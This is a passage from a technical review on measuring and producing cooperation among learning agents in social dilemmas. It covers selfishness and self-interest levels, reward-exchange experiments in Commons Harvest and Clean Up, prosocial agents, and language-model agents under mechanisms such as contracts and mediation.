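| Prisoner's dilemma with n players, where cooperating costs c and gives b to every other player | c / (b(n − 1) − c) | With b = 2 and c = 1, 1 for two players and 0.14 for five |
| Public goods game, where the group multiplies contributions by m and splits them equally | (1 − m/n) / (m − 1) | With m = 2, 0.5 for four players and 0.8 for ten |
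| Traveller's dilemma, where two players name a number from 2 to 100, both get the lower number, and the higher bidder pays the lower one a bonus b | (b − 1) / 2 | 0.5 for a bonus of 2 and 24.5 for a bonus of 50 |

In the Traveller's dilemma, selfish players both name 2 in equilibrium for any bonus above 1. But a large bonus makes cooperation much harder to sustain, and the selfishness level reflects this.

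### Games in which no share is enough

Apt and Schäfer found an infinite level for several well-known games. One is a tragedy of the commons in which each player chooses what fraction of a resource to use. If the fractions add up to t, each player gets its own fraction times 1 − t. The total payoff is then t(1 − t), which is highest when the players use half the resource between them.

Suppose two players each use a quarter, and one of them increases its use by a small amount ε. Its own payoff rises by ε(¼ − ε), while the total falls by ε². For an increase of 0.01, the gain is 0.0024 and the loss is 0.0001, so the appeal factor is 24. For an increase of 0.001, the factor is 249. Whatever λ is, a small enough increase is still worthwhile for the player. This is because the total is at the top of a smooth curve, so a small increase barely lowers it, while the player's own payoff is still rising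 steadily.

No share of the total will lead the players to choose the exact social optimum, as Apt and Schäfer conclude from the result, but a modest share gets them very close. With two players, the equilibrium use of the resource is (1 + λ)/(1.5 + 2λ), which gives the following results.

| λ | Share of the resource used | Total payoff as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 88.9% |
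| 1 | 0.571 | 98.0% |
| 10 | 0.512 | 99.9% |

The level also becomes finite if players can only change their use in steps. With steps of 0.05, the level is 4. An infinite level therefore doesn't mean that concern for others is useless in a commons.

For the same reason, the level is infinite in Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce. It is also infinite in Bertrand competition, where two firms set prices and the cheaper one gets all the customers, because a tiny price cut doubles a firm's profit and hardly changes the joint profit. The social optimum in both games is collusion, because the total leaves out the customers. Matching Pennies has an infinite level for a different reason. It has no equilibrium without randomising, and its payoffs always add up to zero, so giving players a share of the total changes nothing. If players may randomise, its level is 0.

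### Cooperation whatever the others do

At the selfishness level, the social optimum is an equilibrium, but worse equilibria may also exist. Willis and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard for reward exchange, in which each agent keeps a share s of its own reward. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share agents can keep while cooperation is better for each of them whatever the others do.

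With two players, s is 1 − α, and α has to pass both the greed and the fear threshold:

$$s^* = 1 - \frac{\max(T-R,\;P-S)}{T-S}$$

| T, R, P, S | Greed | Fear | Selfishness level | Equivalent α | Self-interest level s* | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The measures agree on the first game because greed is the stronger motive for defecting, so any α that removes greed also removes fear. In the second game, fear is stronger. The selfishness level does not capture fear because it depends only on deviations from mutual cooperation, where nobody is being exploited. The second game is easier than the first by the selfishness level but harder by the self-interest level.

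Agents have to keep slightly less than s* for cooperation to be strictly better. The second game is a borderline case, because an agent that keeps less than half values the other's reward above its own. At exactly half, mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Willis and colleagues would not count this game as a social dilemma, because their definition requires every act of cooperation to raise the total reward, and cooperating while the other player defects doesn't raise it.

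The two measures can also give different results for the effect of group size. In the n-player prisoner's dilemma above, the selfishness level falls as players join, which suggests that the dilemma gets easier. It falls because a larger group has a larger total payoff, so a smaller share of that total provides the same incentive. But s* is b/(b + c) for any number of players, which is two thirds when b = 2 and c = 1.

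The appropriate standard depends on what players can expect of each other. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) analyses the second game with 2 subtracted from every payoff, which changes nothing strategically. Each player maximises its own payoff plus w times the other's and knows only its own w. If w is equally likely to be anywhere between the game's two thresholds, 1/3 and 1 on this scale, the same players and payoffs produce two symmetric equilibria, one in which everyone cooperates and one in which nobody does.

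The bad equilibrium is fragile in this example. If players expect 10% of others to cooperate, about 14% have reason to do so, and if they expect 14%, about 20% do. Defection lasts only if everyone is certain that nobody will cooperate. But Hashidate also shows that players who distrust their own estimate of how many others will cooperate may defect even when the estimate is right and gives them reason to cooperate.

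Results from human players fit the thresholds fairly well. Hashidate cites an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini with T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1, in which only the payoff for mutual cooperation varied. The last two columns of the table below can be calculated from the payoffs.

| R | Share who cooperated | α at which mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium | Selfishness level |
|---|---|---|---|
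| 3 | 23% | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 51% | 0.33 | 1 |
| 6 | 60% | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Cooperation rose as the required α fell, although many theories would predict more cooperation when it pays more. The selfishness level doesn't follow the same pattern. It measures how hard it is to sustain mutual cooperation only if mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff. When R is 3 or 4, the total is at least as high if exactly one player defects, so the level instead measures how much concern would keep the exploited player cooperating.

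### Estimates for Commons Harvest and Clean Up

Harvest and Cleanup have too many possible policies to list, so researchers have to estimate s* by training agents. Willis and colleagues (2025) used three games from the Melting Pot suite: Commons Harvest and Clean Up, each with seven agents, and Externality Mushrooms, with five. Each agent had its own neural network, trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

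1. Training began with a single agent, and the researchers added the others gradually. Each agent kept all of its own reward.
2. They then introduced reward exchange and lowered s in steps, continuing to train the same policies. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 time steps, and they repeated the whole process with five random seeds.
3. They found the value of s with the highest average total reward and used Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with one benchmark, to see which other values did significantly worse. The significance threshold was 0.1.
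4. Their estimate of s* was the largest s that did not do significantly worse.

The researchers deliberately started from selfish policies. If agents leave a selfish equilibrium once they share enough reward, that is some evidence that they would learn to cooperate from any starting policies, which is the closest practical equivalent to cooperation being a dominant strategy.

In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents maintained the apples, but groups of five to seven quickly ate them all. In one recorded run of Clean Up, three of the selfish agents cleaned the river at the start, left when apples appeared, and returned only when the apples ran out. The table shows the total reward after training with values of s near the estimates.

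| Game | s | Mean total reward | Standard deviation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 0.46 | 208 | 231 | 0.01 |
| | 0.33 | 295 | 171 | 0.01 |
| | 0.29 | 540 | 45 | benchmark |
| | 0.25 | 510 | 48 | 0.17 |
| | 0.22 | 524 | 30 | 0.27 |
| Clean Up | 0.33 | 3,646 | 416 | 0.00 |
| | 0.29 | 4,173 | 374 | 0.06 |
| | 0.25 | 4,613 | 439 | benchmark |
| | 0.22 | 4,289 | 674 | 0.20 |
| | 0.18 | 4,313 | 504 | 0.17 |

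Willis and colleagues conclude that s* is at least 0.29 and below 0.33 in Commons Harvest, and at least 0.25 and below 0.29 in Clean Up. An agent that keeps 29% of its reward gets about 12% of each of the other six agents' rewards, so it counts its own reward 2.5 times as much as any other agent's. At s = 0.25, it counts its own reward twice as much. An agent would count all seven rewards equally at s = 1/7, or about 0.14, so neither game requires impartial agents.

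The evidence is stronger for Commons Harvest, where the average total nearly doubled between s = 0.33 and s = 0.29 and the runs became much more alike. In Clean Up, s = 0.29 failed the test with a p-value of 0.06. It would have passed under the more common threshold of 0.05, and the two games would have had the same estimate. The method also counts a failure to detect a difference as no difference. With only five runs per value, it could miss a real shortfall and overestimate s*.

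The benchmark is also below the true social optimum. In Commons Harvest, a lone agent collected more than seven agents did together at any value of s, so the group would have earned more if one agent had harvested as it did when alone and the other six had stayed out of the way. The estimate therefore measures how much sharing it takes to reach the best result these learners achieved.

The researchers also tested whether each game was a dilemma by mixing cooperative and defecting policies over 225 episodes. In Commons Harvest, the defecting policy earned more no matter how many others cooperated, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Guo and colleagues had found incentives closer to a Stag Hunt in their open Harvest, but the maps and trained policies differed, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

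Externality Mushrooms failed the test. The total reward was highest when one of the five agents used the defecting policy, and agents generally did better with the cooperative one. As described earlier, eating green mushrooms benefits even selfish agents, so there was no conflict of interest for reward exchange to resolve. The experiment showed that the game isn't a public goods dilemma, even though its rules look like those of one.

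### Other learners and other starting points

Willis and colleagues checked their estimates by training new groups from agents that had only ever played alone. These groups did not learn to cooperate when they shared nothing, but they did at s* and, more slowly, at a value slightly above the estimated range. Agents that start in a selfish equilibrium seem to need more sharing than agents with no experience of each other. The two measures differ in a similar way, since making cooperation possible can take less concern for others than ruling out every other outcome.

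A different learning algorithm could give a very different estimate of s*. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) trained self-interested agents against a varied set of partners. The agents were sequence models, which can adapt to a partner during play. This made them vulnerable to extortion, and the pressure they put on each other led them to cooperate. If the same happened in Harvest, agents could keep all of their reward and the estimate of s* would be 1. Similarly, in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents that took account of how their partners learn attacked each other less and harvested more in a two-player version of Cleanup.

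An estimate from training therefore depends on the learner as well as the game, unlike the levels for the payoff tables, which follow from best replies alone.

### Units, welfare and unequal weights

Both measures stay the same if every player's payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number, but not if only one player's are. In the earlier example with player 1's payoffs in dollars and player 2's in dimes, the highest total is 50, and the "optimum" is now the outcome in which player 1 cooperates and player 2 exploits this by defecting. Player 1 would gain 1 by defecting too, but the total would fall by 39, so the selfishness level drops from 2 to about 0.03.

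Rewards are comparable in a simulation where every agent earns 1 point per apple, but they may not be elsewhere. Mohamed and colleagues have each agent estimate other agents' outcomes instead of using their rewards. These agents started and sustained cooperation in all three games tested. In Commons Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards still produced more, but the extra went to a few agents. A weight on such an estimate isn't a share of anyone's actual reward, so we can't compare it directly with s*.

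The choice of what counts as welfare matters too. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replace payoffs with their logarithms, which favours equal outcomes. For mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium, the weight on the other player's log payoff, relative to a weight of 1 on one's own, must then be at least

$$\frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}$$

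Logarithms need positive payoffs, so suppose we add 1 to each payoff in the first game. The required weight is then 0.29, compared with 0.67 for ordinary payoffs on the same scale. If we add 10 instead, the weight is 0.55. With logarithms, the required weight therefore depends on the constant we add, whereas adding a constant does not change Apt and Schäfer's measure.

Using a single number also means assuming that each player cares equally about all the others. In a three-player example from *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, each player can either take 1 for itself or give 3 to the next player in a circle. If the players share equally with both of the others, they can keep at most 60% of their rewards. If each shares only with the player whose cooperation benefits it, they can keep 75%. With seven players in the circle, the figures are 33% and 75%. The estimates for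 Commons Harvest and Clean Up may be low partly because agents in those experiments had to share with everyone, including any that hardly affected them.

Players can also have different weights. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) gives each player a separate weight. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) mixes altruists with selfish players and finds cases where a fairly small group of altruists raises total welfare. The average weight isn't enough to predict the outcome. In the first game, weights of 0.8 and 0 average 0.4, but the player with a weight of 0 still defects.

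### A property of the payoff table

Researchers have to decide which payoffs are material before calculating either measure. Apt and Schäfer prove that any payoff table could be the result of adding a share of the total to some other table, so a reader can't tell from the table alone whether its payoffs are material. For example, suppose the material payoffs are T = 10, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −5, and each player adds the whole total to its own payoff (λ = 1). The results are 15, 9, 3 and 0, which are the familiar 5, 3, 1 and 0 multiplied by 3. If 5, 3, 1 and 0 are the material payoffs, the selfishness level is 2. If they already include this much concern, the level of the underlying game is 7.

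Once the material payoffs are fixed, the number describes the structure of the game, specifically how strongly the rules and payoffs reward defection relative to the harm it does. The calculation uses no information about actual players, although Apt and Schäfer present their level as a measure of the players' willingness to cooperate, and the names of both measures suggest a trait of the players. Two selfish strangers and two close friends who play for 5, 3, 1 and 0 dollars face the same selfishness level of 2, and the friends cooperate only if they care enough about each other to meet it.

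When agents in an experiment cooperate at s = 0.29, this doesn't show whether they care about each other, because the 71% of its reward that each agent gives up could represent a preference, a contract or a rule of the environment.

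## Changing the agents and changing the game in experiments

If everyone agrees on the material payoffs in advance, experiments can measure the separate effects of motives and structure. In one experiment, the experimenter keeps the rules and material payoffs fixed, changes how much the agents care about each other, and counts the apples they collect. A second experiment keeps the agents' concern for each other fixed and changes the rules or material payoffs. The sceptic may still say that agents who care more are playing a new game, but the sceptic and the optimist can agree on how many apples the agents collected.

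When agents with disposition d play the material game g, the material outcome is y(d, g). Changing the agents' disposition to d′ changes the outcome by y(d′, g) − y(d, g), and changing the game to g′ changes it by y(d, g′) − y(d, g). The effect of changing the agents can depend on the game, and the effect of changing the game can depend on the agents. Caring agents may do much better than selfish ones in one game and no better, or worse, in another, so an experiment in a single game can't measure the effect of caring in general.

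### One prosocial agent in a Stag Hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer describe their approach as "modifying our agents while keeping the game constant". In their basic model of a Stag Hunt, each player has a belief about how likely the other is to hunt, and chooses the best reply to it. The belief rises when the other player hunts and falls when the other forages. A player with prosocial weight α hunts if its belief is above

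$$p^* = \frac{(P-S) - \alpha(T-S)}{R+P-S-T}$$

If both players start above their thresholds, both hunt, which makes them more confident, so they keep hunting. If both start below, they settle on foraging. If only one starts above, the hunter loses confidence while the forager gains it, and the result depends on which one switches first.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising either player's α enlarges the set of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting. When α reaches (P − S)/(T − S), the fear threshold derived earlier, p* falls to 0. A player with a higher α hunts whatever it expects its partner to do, and even a selfish partner then learns to hunt. In the earlier Stag Hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, one player with α above 2/3 is enough for both to learn to hunt.

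In their simplest test, joint hunting had a payoff of 2, and foraging had a payoff of 1 whatever the other player did. They varied the payoff for hunting alone. Their prosocial agents had α = 0.5, below this game's fear threshold of 1, so foraging was still the best reply to a partner who was sure to forage. Concern for others could therefore help only by changing which of the two equilibria the agents reached.

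Suppose a player who hunts alone loses 3. A selfish player then has to be 80% sure that its partner will hunt too, and a player with α = 0.5 has to be 40% sure. If starting beliefs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the model gives these probabilities.

| Players | Both start above their thresholds | Both start below | One above, one below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 4% | 64% | 32% |
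| One with α = 0.5 | 12% | 32% | 56% |
| Both with α = 0.5 | 36% | 16% | 48% |

The agents in the experiment directly adjusted their probability of hunting and had no explicit beliefs, so these figures are only a guide. Selfish agents often failed to hunt together when hunting alone carried a large penalty. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, although neither change guaranteed success.

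The prosocial agent also earned more points for itself, because joint hunting is better for both players. An owner who cares only about their own agent's points could therefore benefit from making it prosocial. The same change would hurt the owner in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where each owner did better by building a selfish agent.

Making one agent in a pair prosocial also changes the environment of its selfish partner. The partner has the same reward and learning algorithm as before, but it learns to hunt because it now meets an agent that hunts more often. A study therefore needs to specify whose disposition it changed, and it should include runs that change only one agent. If every agent changes at once, researchers can't separate the effect of an agent's own motive from the effect of its partners' motives.

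One agent's influence on a group depends on the game's structure. Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested groups of five, in which each agent chose one action and played it against everyone it was connected to. When four agents were connected only to a fifth in the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. When all five were connected to one another, a single prosocial agent had little effect. In a game where the laziest of five players determined everyone's benefit, the group coordinated poorly even if all five were prosocial.

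How agents moved around the grid also affected the results. In a grid version of the Stag Hunt, the stag chases the nearest agent and injures any agent that meets it alone. An agent exploring at random is usually alone when the stag reaches it, so even a prosocial agent learned to stay away, and making only one agent prosocial helped little. Two prosocial agents did better because each had a reason to join the hunt and spare the other an injury. In another grid game, a young plant gave 1 point to the agent that picked it, while a mature plant gave 2 points to both agents. Agents often picked mature plants by accident, and one prosocial agent was enough to help its partner learn to wait.

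### Scarcity, patience and network size

Leibo and colleagues kept the agents selfish and changed the game. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and an agent that hits the other twice with a beam removes it for a while. Hitting earns no points, so an agent's only reason to do it is to have the apples to itself. The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed away. After 40 million training steps, agents used the beam most when apples were scarce and removal lasted longest, and they mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful. The reward formula was the same in every condition, so the difference in aggression came from the changes to the game.

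Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents without giving them any concern for one another. They ran these tests in Gathering and in Wolfpack, where two wolves get a larger reward if they are close together when one of them catches the prey. Defection means using the beam in Gathering and hunting alone in Wolfpack.

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting future rewards less | More defection | More defection |
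| Learning from a larger store of past experience | Less defection | Less defection |
| A larger neural network | More defection | Less defection |

The effect of network size reverses because different skills are hard in the two games. Aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, so in Gathering a larger network makes defection easier to learn. In Wolfpack, coordinating with the other wolf is the difficult part, so a larger network helps the agents cooperate. The effects also depend on the environment. Patient agents were more aggressive in Gathering because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later, but even they didn't learn to attack when apples grew back faster than one agent could eat them.

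Changing the agents can therefore change how much they cooperate without changing anyone's motives. The sceptic can't describe all these changes as new games either, because the definition of a Markov game includes the discount factor but not the size of an agent's neural network. Two groups can play the same Markov game, with the same effective payoffs, and defect at different rates because one has learned a skill that the other hasn't.

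### A social term that makes learning easier

Adding an other-regarding term can also change what agents manage to learn, apart from any change in their incentives. Hughes and colleagues tested this by delaying the penalties for inequity. In Cleanup, they used agents that lose reward when they are ahead of the others, which they liken to guilt, and in Harvest, agents that lose reward when they are behind, which they liken to envy. Both kinds improved cooperation when the penalty arrived promptly, but not when it was delayed.

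Delaying the penalty barely changes an agent's incentive to avoid inequality, apart from some extra discounting, but the agent can no longer easily tell which of its actions led to the penalty. Hughes and colleagues call the prompt penalty an "early warning system". An agent that free-rides in Cleanup loses reward as soon as it gets ahead, long before it could connect its behaviour with the shortage of apples that follows.

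The delay doesn't prove that incentives were irrelevant, because the agents may have been unable to learn from the delayed penalty at all. In that case, their concern for others could not have affected their behavior. But agents whose social term arrives promptly have different incentives from selfish agents and also receive faster feedback, so comparing the two groups can't show that concern for others caused the whole difference.

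The agents may also differ in the information they receive. The inequity-averse agents could observe a running total of every player's rewards. A fair comparison would give selfish agents the same totals, because they could also use them, for instance to notice that others are eating more than usual.

In Harvest, one agent with the envy penalty was enough to make the five-agent group's harvest sustainable, because it fined agents that took too many apples. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, since fining a free-rider does not directly make cleaning more attractive. The guilt penalty worked well there, with two of the five agents regularly cleaning the river, but most of the group had to have it, and guilty agents were easy to exploit.

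Agents in Harvest ate many more apples when one of them was envious, but they lost a lot of reward to fines. Envy therefore looks more successful if the material payoff counts only apples than if it also subtracts the fines.

### Dividing the credit

Even a perfect experiment may not be able to say how much of the cooperation came from motives and how much from structure. Consider a donation game in which each of two players can pay 1 to give the other 3. The designer can raise the players' prosocial weight α, or impose a fine f on anyone who doesn't donate. A player compares the value of donating with the value of keeping the 1 and paying the fine. Donating is better by

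$$3\alpha - (1-\alpha) + (1-\alpha)f$$

The table shows two experiments, each with a low and a high value of α and of the fine.

| Experiment | α | Fine | Advantage of donating | Players' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −1 | Defect |
| A | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | Defect |
| A | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Defect |
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Cooperate |
| B | 0 | 0 | −1 | Defect |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | Cooperate |
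| B | 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Cooperate |
| B | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.04 | Cooperate |

In experiment A, players cooperate only if the designer raises both the fine and α, which sets the players' motive. The first change has no effect until the second is made, so whichever change comes second seems to cause all the cooperation. In experiment B, either change is enough, so whichever comes first seems to cause all the cooperation and the other seems to do nothing.

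Averaging over the two orders gives motive and structure half the credit each in both experiments, although one experiment needs both changes and the other needs only one. A designer who relied on these shares couldn't tell whether it was safe to remove the fine.

Another way to divide the credit is an analysis of variance, which splits the variation in an outcome into a part for each factor and a part for their combination, called the interaction. Leaving fines aside, a pair earns a total of 4 if both donate and 0 if neither does. With equal numbers of pairs in each of the four conditions, α, the fine and the interaction each account for a third of the variation, again in both experiments.

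These shares also depend on which pairs the researcher studied. Suppose that in experiment A half the pairs have α = 0.2, but 90% of pairs face the fine, whatever their α. The share for α is now 82% and the share for the fine is 9%. If instead 90% of pairs have α = 0.2 and half face the fine, the shares swap, even though the players respond to α and the fine in the same way in both samples.

Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, objected on these grounds to estimates of how much of a human trait is due to genes. If two people lay bricks for a wall, one can count each person's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks does not show how much of the wall each of them built. Lewontin also distinguishes finding out which of two alternative causes produced a result from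 dividing a result between causes that worked together. Motive and structure work together in experiment A, although the question "Was it motive or structure?" suggests that they are alternatives.

The philosopher Elliott Sober discussed the same problem in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988). Physics has clear examples of both kinds of case. If gravity and an electric field pull on a particle in the same direction, their forces add, so we can say how much each contributes. But the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses, so it can't be divided into a part due to each mass.

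Lewontin likewise allows an exception when effects add up. The incentives in the donation game are nearly additive. In experiment A, raising α alone increases the advantage of donating by 0.8, raising the fine alone increases it by 0.5, and raising both increases it by 1.2. We could reasonably say that α contributed more to the incentive. Cooperation can't be divided between α and the fine in this way because it appears only when the advantage rises above zero.

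Lewontin recommends studying the norm of reaction instead of shares. In biology, the norm of reaction gives the trait that each genotype produces in each environment. The counterpart here is a table of material outcomes for each disposition in each game, like the one above. We can use it to find the effect of a specific change. For example, raising α from 0 to 0.2 makes the players cooperate when there is a fine of 0.5, but has no effect without a fine.

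### The same instruction in different games

Language models make it easier to fill in such a table, because an experimenter can change an agent's disposition by changing its instructions. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for three repeated games, with instructions that called for either a collective or a selfish attitude. The models described each strategy in words and then turned it into a program, so the researchers could run it in large groups.

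In the public goods game, contributions double and everyone shares the result. In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit of 2 if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, heavy use reduces a stock that would otherwise recover. The table shows how often the strategies cooperated, averaged over every possible history of the other players' choices in a short four-player game.

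| Model | Attitude | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Collective | 68% | 79% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Selfish | 8% | 19% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Collective | 39% | 70% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Selfish | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Collective | 67% | 91% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Selfish | 9% | 24% | 15% |

The collective attitude raised cooperation in every case, but by very different amounts. For Claude, cooperation rose by 60 percentage points in the public goods game and 23 in the common pool game. The effect also depended on the model. In the public goods game, Gemini's collective strategies usually cooperated only if all three other players had cooperated in the previous round, while the other models' strategies often required only one.

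More cooperation didn't always improve the outcome. In the collective risk game, once half the group has contributed, further contributions achieve nothing. Replacing selfish strategies with collective ones therefore helped until about half the group's strategies had the collective attitude, and hurt after that. Group size also affected the results in the common pool game. Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four with any mixture of attitudes, but in groups of 64 even a fully collective group reached only half of the possible range of welfare.

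Willis and colleagues also let simulated users copy the models and attitudes of more successful users. In the common pool game, 56% of users ended up with a collective attitude when groups had four members, compared with 19% when they had 64. Welfare was 91% of the possible range in the small groups and 15% in the large ones. Changing the group size affected play immediately and, more slowly, which attitudes survived.

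### What counts as the same agent

To compare games with the agents held fixed, an experimenter has to know what makes an agent in one game the same as an agent in another. This is easy for two versions of Gathering that differ only in how fast apples grow. It is much harder if the new game has different actions, because a network trained to choose between eight movements on a grid has no output for signing a contract.

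To put an agent in a new game, an experimenter could train a new network with the old reward formula, which keeps the agent's motive but not its skills or habits. Moving the trained network into the new game keeps the skills and habits but not the motive, and is possible only if the two games have compatible actions. A researcher could call either result the original agent, although the two might behave quite differently in the new game.

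Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *CoopEval* that designers have to build reinforcement learning agents for one particular cooperation mechanism, which makes it hard to define "the same" agent under another. A language model can read the rules of any mechanism and respond to them, so they tested the same six models, released in 2024 and 2025, under several mechanisms and told each model to maximise its own points.

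They used a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a Traveller's dilemma, and a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. The models played each game once without help and then with the following mechanisms:

- With repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and can see the previous three rounds.
- With reputation, players change partners every round and can see how their new partner behaved before. In one version they can also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved.
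- With mediation, players can let a mediator choose for them, and the mediator's choice depends on who else has done so.
- With contracts, players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. In the next table, 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which more successful models became more common.

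| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | Not applicable |
| Reputation, with the partner's record only | 32% | Not applicable |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The models, their instructions and the underlying payoffs stayed the same, so the first column is good evidence that mechanisms can greatly change what nominally selfish agents achieve. Equilibrium analysis would not have predicted the ranking. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each type of mechanism, though some types require a long enough record or a high enough chance of further rounds. But everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, and the proof doesn't determine which one the models will reach.

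The mechanisms also changed how the models ranked. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned the least of the six models under both forms of reputation (20% and 9%) and the most with contracts (114%). A player can earn more than 100% by exploiting a cooperator or receiving a payment.

Selection removed what little cooperation there was without a mechanism, but brought the group close to full cooperation with repetition, mediation or contracts. It produced a different mixture of models in each setting, so the last column compares the combined effect of a mechanism and the population it selects, rather than the effect of the mechanism on a fixed group of agents.

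A language model's motives may change with the description of the game, even if its weights and the instruction to maximise its points stay the same. Tewolde and colleagues had another model classify the reasons that the players gave for their decisions. Self-interest was common under all the mechanisms, while trust and influence over the partner appeared often with repetition and reputation but rarely otherwise. The models may have pursued one goal by different means, or the descriptions may have prompted somewhat different goals. We can't tell which from their stated reasons, because a model's explanation may leave out what determined its choice.

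It would help to have selfish and prosocial versions of each model play under every mechanism, so that the experimenter could check whether an instruction has a recognisable effect in all of them. Willis and colleagues used four synonyms for each attitude and found that strategies written for one synonym almost always resembled those written for the other three. The exception was the word "collective" in the common pool game, which suggests that the same word can lose its usual effect when the game changes.

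### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can learn to cooperate with one another without learning to cooperate with anyone else. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) studied how agents handle new partners. They first trained groups with different social value orientations. Their formula multiplies an agent's own reward by the cosine of its target angle and the others' average reward by the sine, then adds the two. It therefore rewards a larger total, unlike the ratio McKee and colleagues used. A target angle of 75° is equivalent to α = 0.79.

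Four such agents, with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, learned clearly different policies in grid versions of the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. Madhushani and colleagues froze these policies and trained a new, entirely selfish agent to play against them. For comparison, they trained other selfish agents against frozen partners that were all selfish. They then tested the new agents with partners that none of them had trained with, including players that always cooperated, always defected, or copied the other player's last move.

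In the Stag Hunt, the agent trained with varied partners tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. The agent trained with selfish partners always defected, because its partners had. Both agents had the same selfish reward and played the same material game. Their policies differed only because their training partners had different motivations, so the first agent's cooperation with cooperators was not evidence of concern for others.

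In the prisoner's dilemma, varied partners did not help. The frozen partners either cooperated or defected regardless of what the new agent did, so the new agent learned to always defect. It then did badly with unfamiliar partners that would have cooperated if it had. The scores below are averaged over the tests, with 1 as the best result in each test and 0 as the worst.

| Game | Trained with varied partners | Trained with selfish partners |
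|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |

The benefit in the Stag Hunt is small and, with only three training runs for each type of partner, could easily be due to chance. The change in behaviour is clearer than the change in score.

New partners can also help distinguish motives. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a selfish agent does best to defect against a partner that always cooperates, while an agent with α above 0.4 does best to cooperate. A partner that returns cooperation in a repeated game is less informative, since a selfish agent may cooperate with it for its own benefit. An experimenter who tests only with responsive partners could therefore mistake a patient selfish agent for a caring one.

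### A design that separates the effects

An experiment in Cleanup could combine these comparisons as follows.

1. Before training, the researchers declare the material payoffs, for instance 1 point per apple, with the usual costs for firing the beam and being hit. They also report apples and fines separately, so that readers can apply another valuation.
2. They choose three prosocial weights, including zero, and three versions of the rules, for instance no fine, a small fine and a large fine for agents that never clean. They train groups with every combination. The estimated self-interest level can help them choose weights on either side of the point where cooperation should appear.
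3. In some groups every agent has the chosen weight, and in others only one does.
4. They test the finished agents with unfamiliar partners, and then let them continue learning in a new game.

Using ten random seeds for each combination and repeating the experiment in Harvest, with fines for overharvesting, would take 180 training runs for the groups in which every agent has the chosen weight. This is realistic, since McKee and colleagues trained 184 populations.

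The researchers also need to separate the effect of concern for others from the effect of easier learning. All agents should receive the same observations, including any running totals of rewards. One group of selfish agents could receive potential-based shaping that gives prompt feedback for cleaning without changing the equilibria. If these agents clean as much as the prosocial ones, better feedback was enough to produce the cleaning, and the experiment gives no reason to think that concern for others was necessary. Another group could receive the prosocial term after a delay, as in the experiment by Hughes and colleagues.

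A further control is to train agents with a prosocial weight until they cooperate, then set the weight to zero and continue training. If cooperation breaks down, the agents needed the continuing incentive. If it lasts, selfish agents may have been able to sustain it all along, and the prosocial term helped them find it. But cooperation could also last because the agents have stopped exploring, so the researchers should make them explore again and check whether they find that defection earns more reward.

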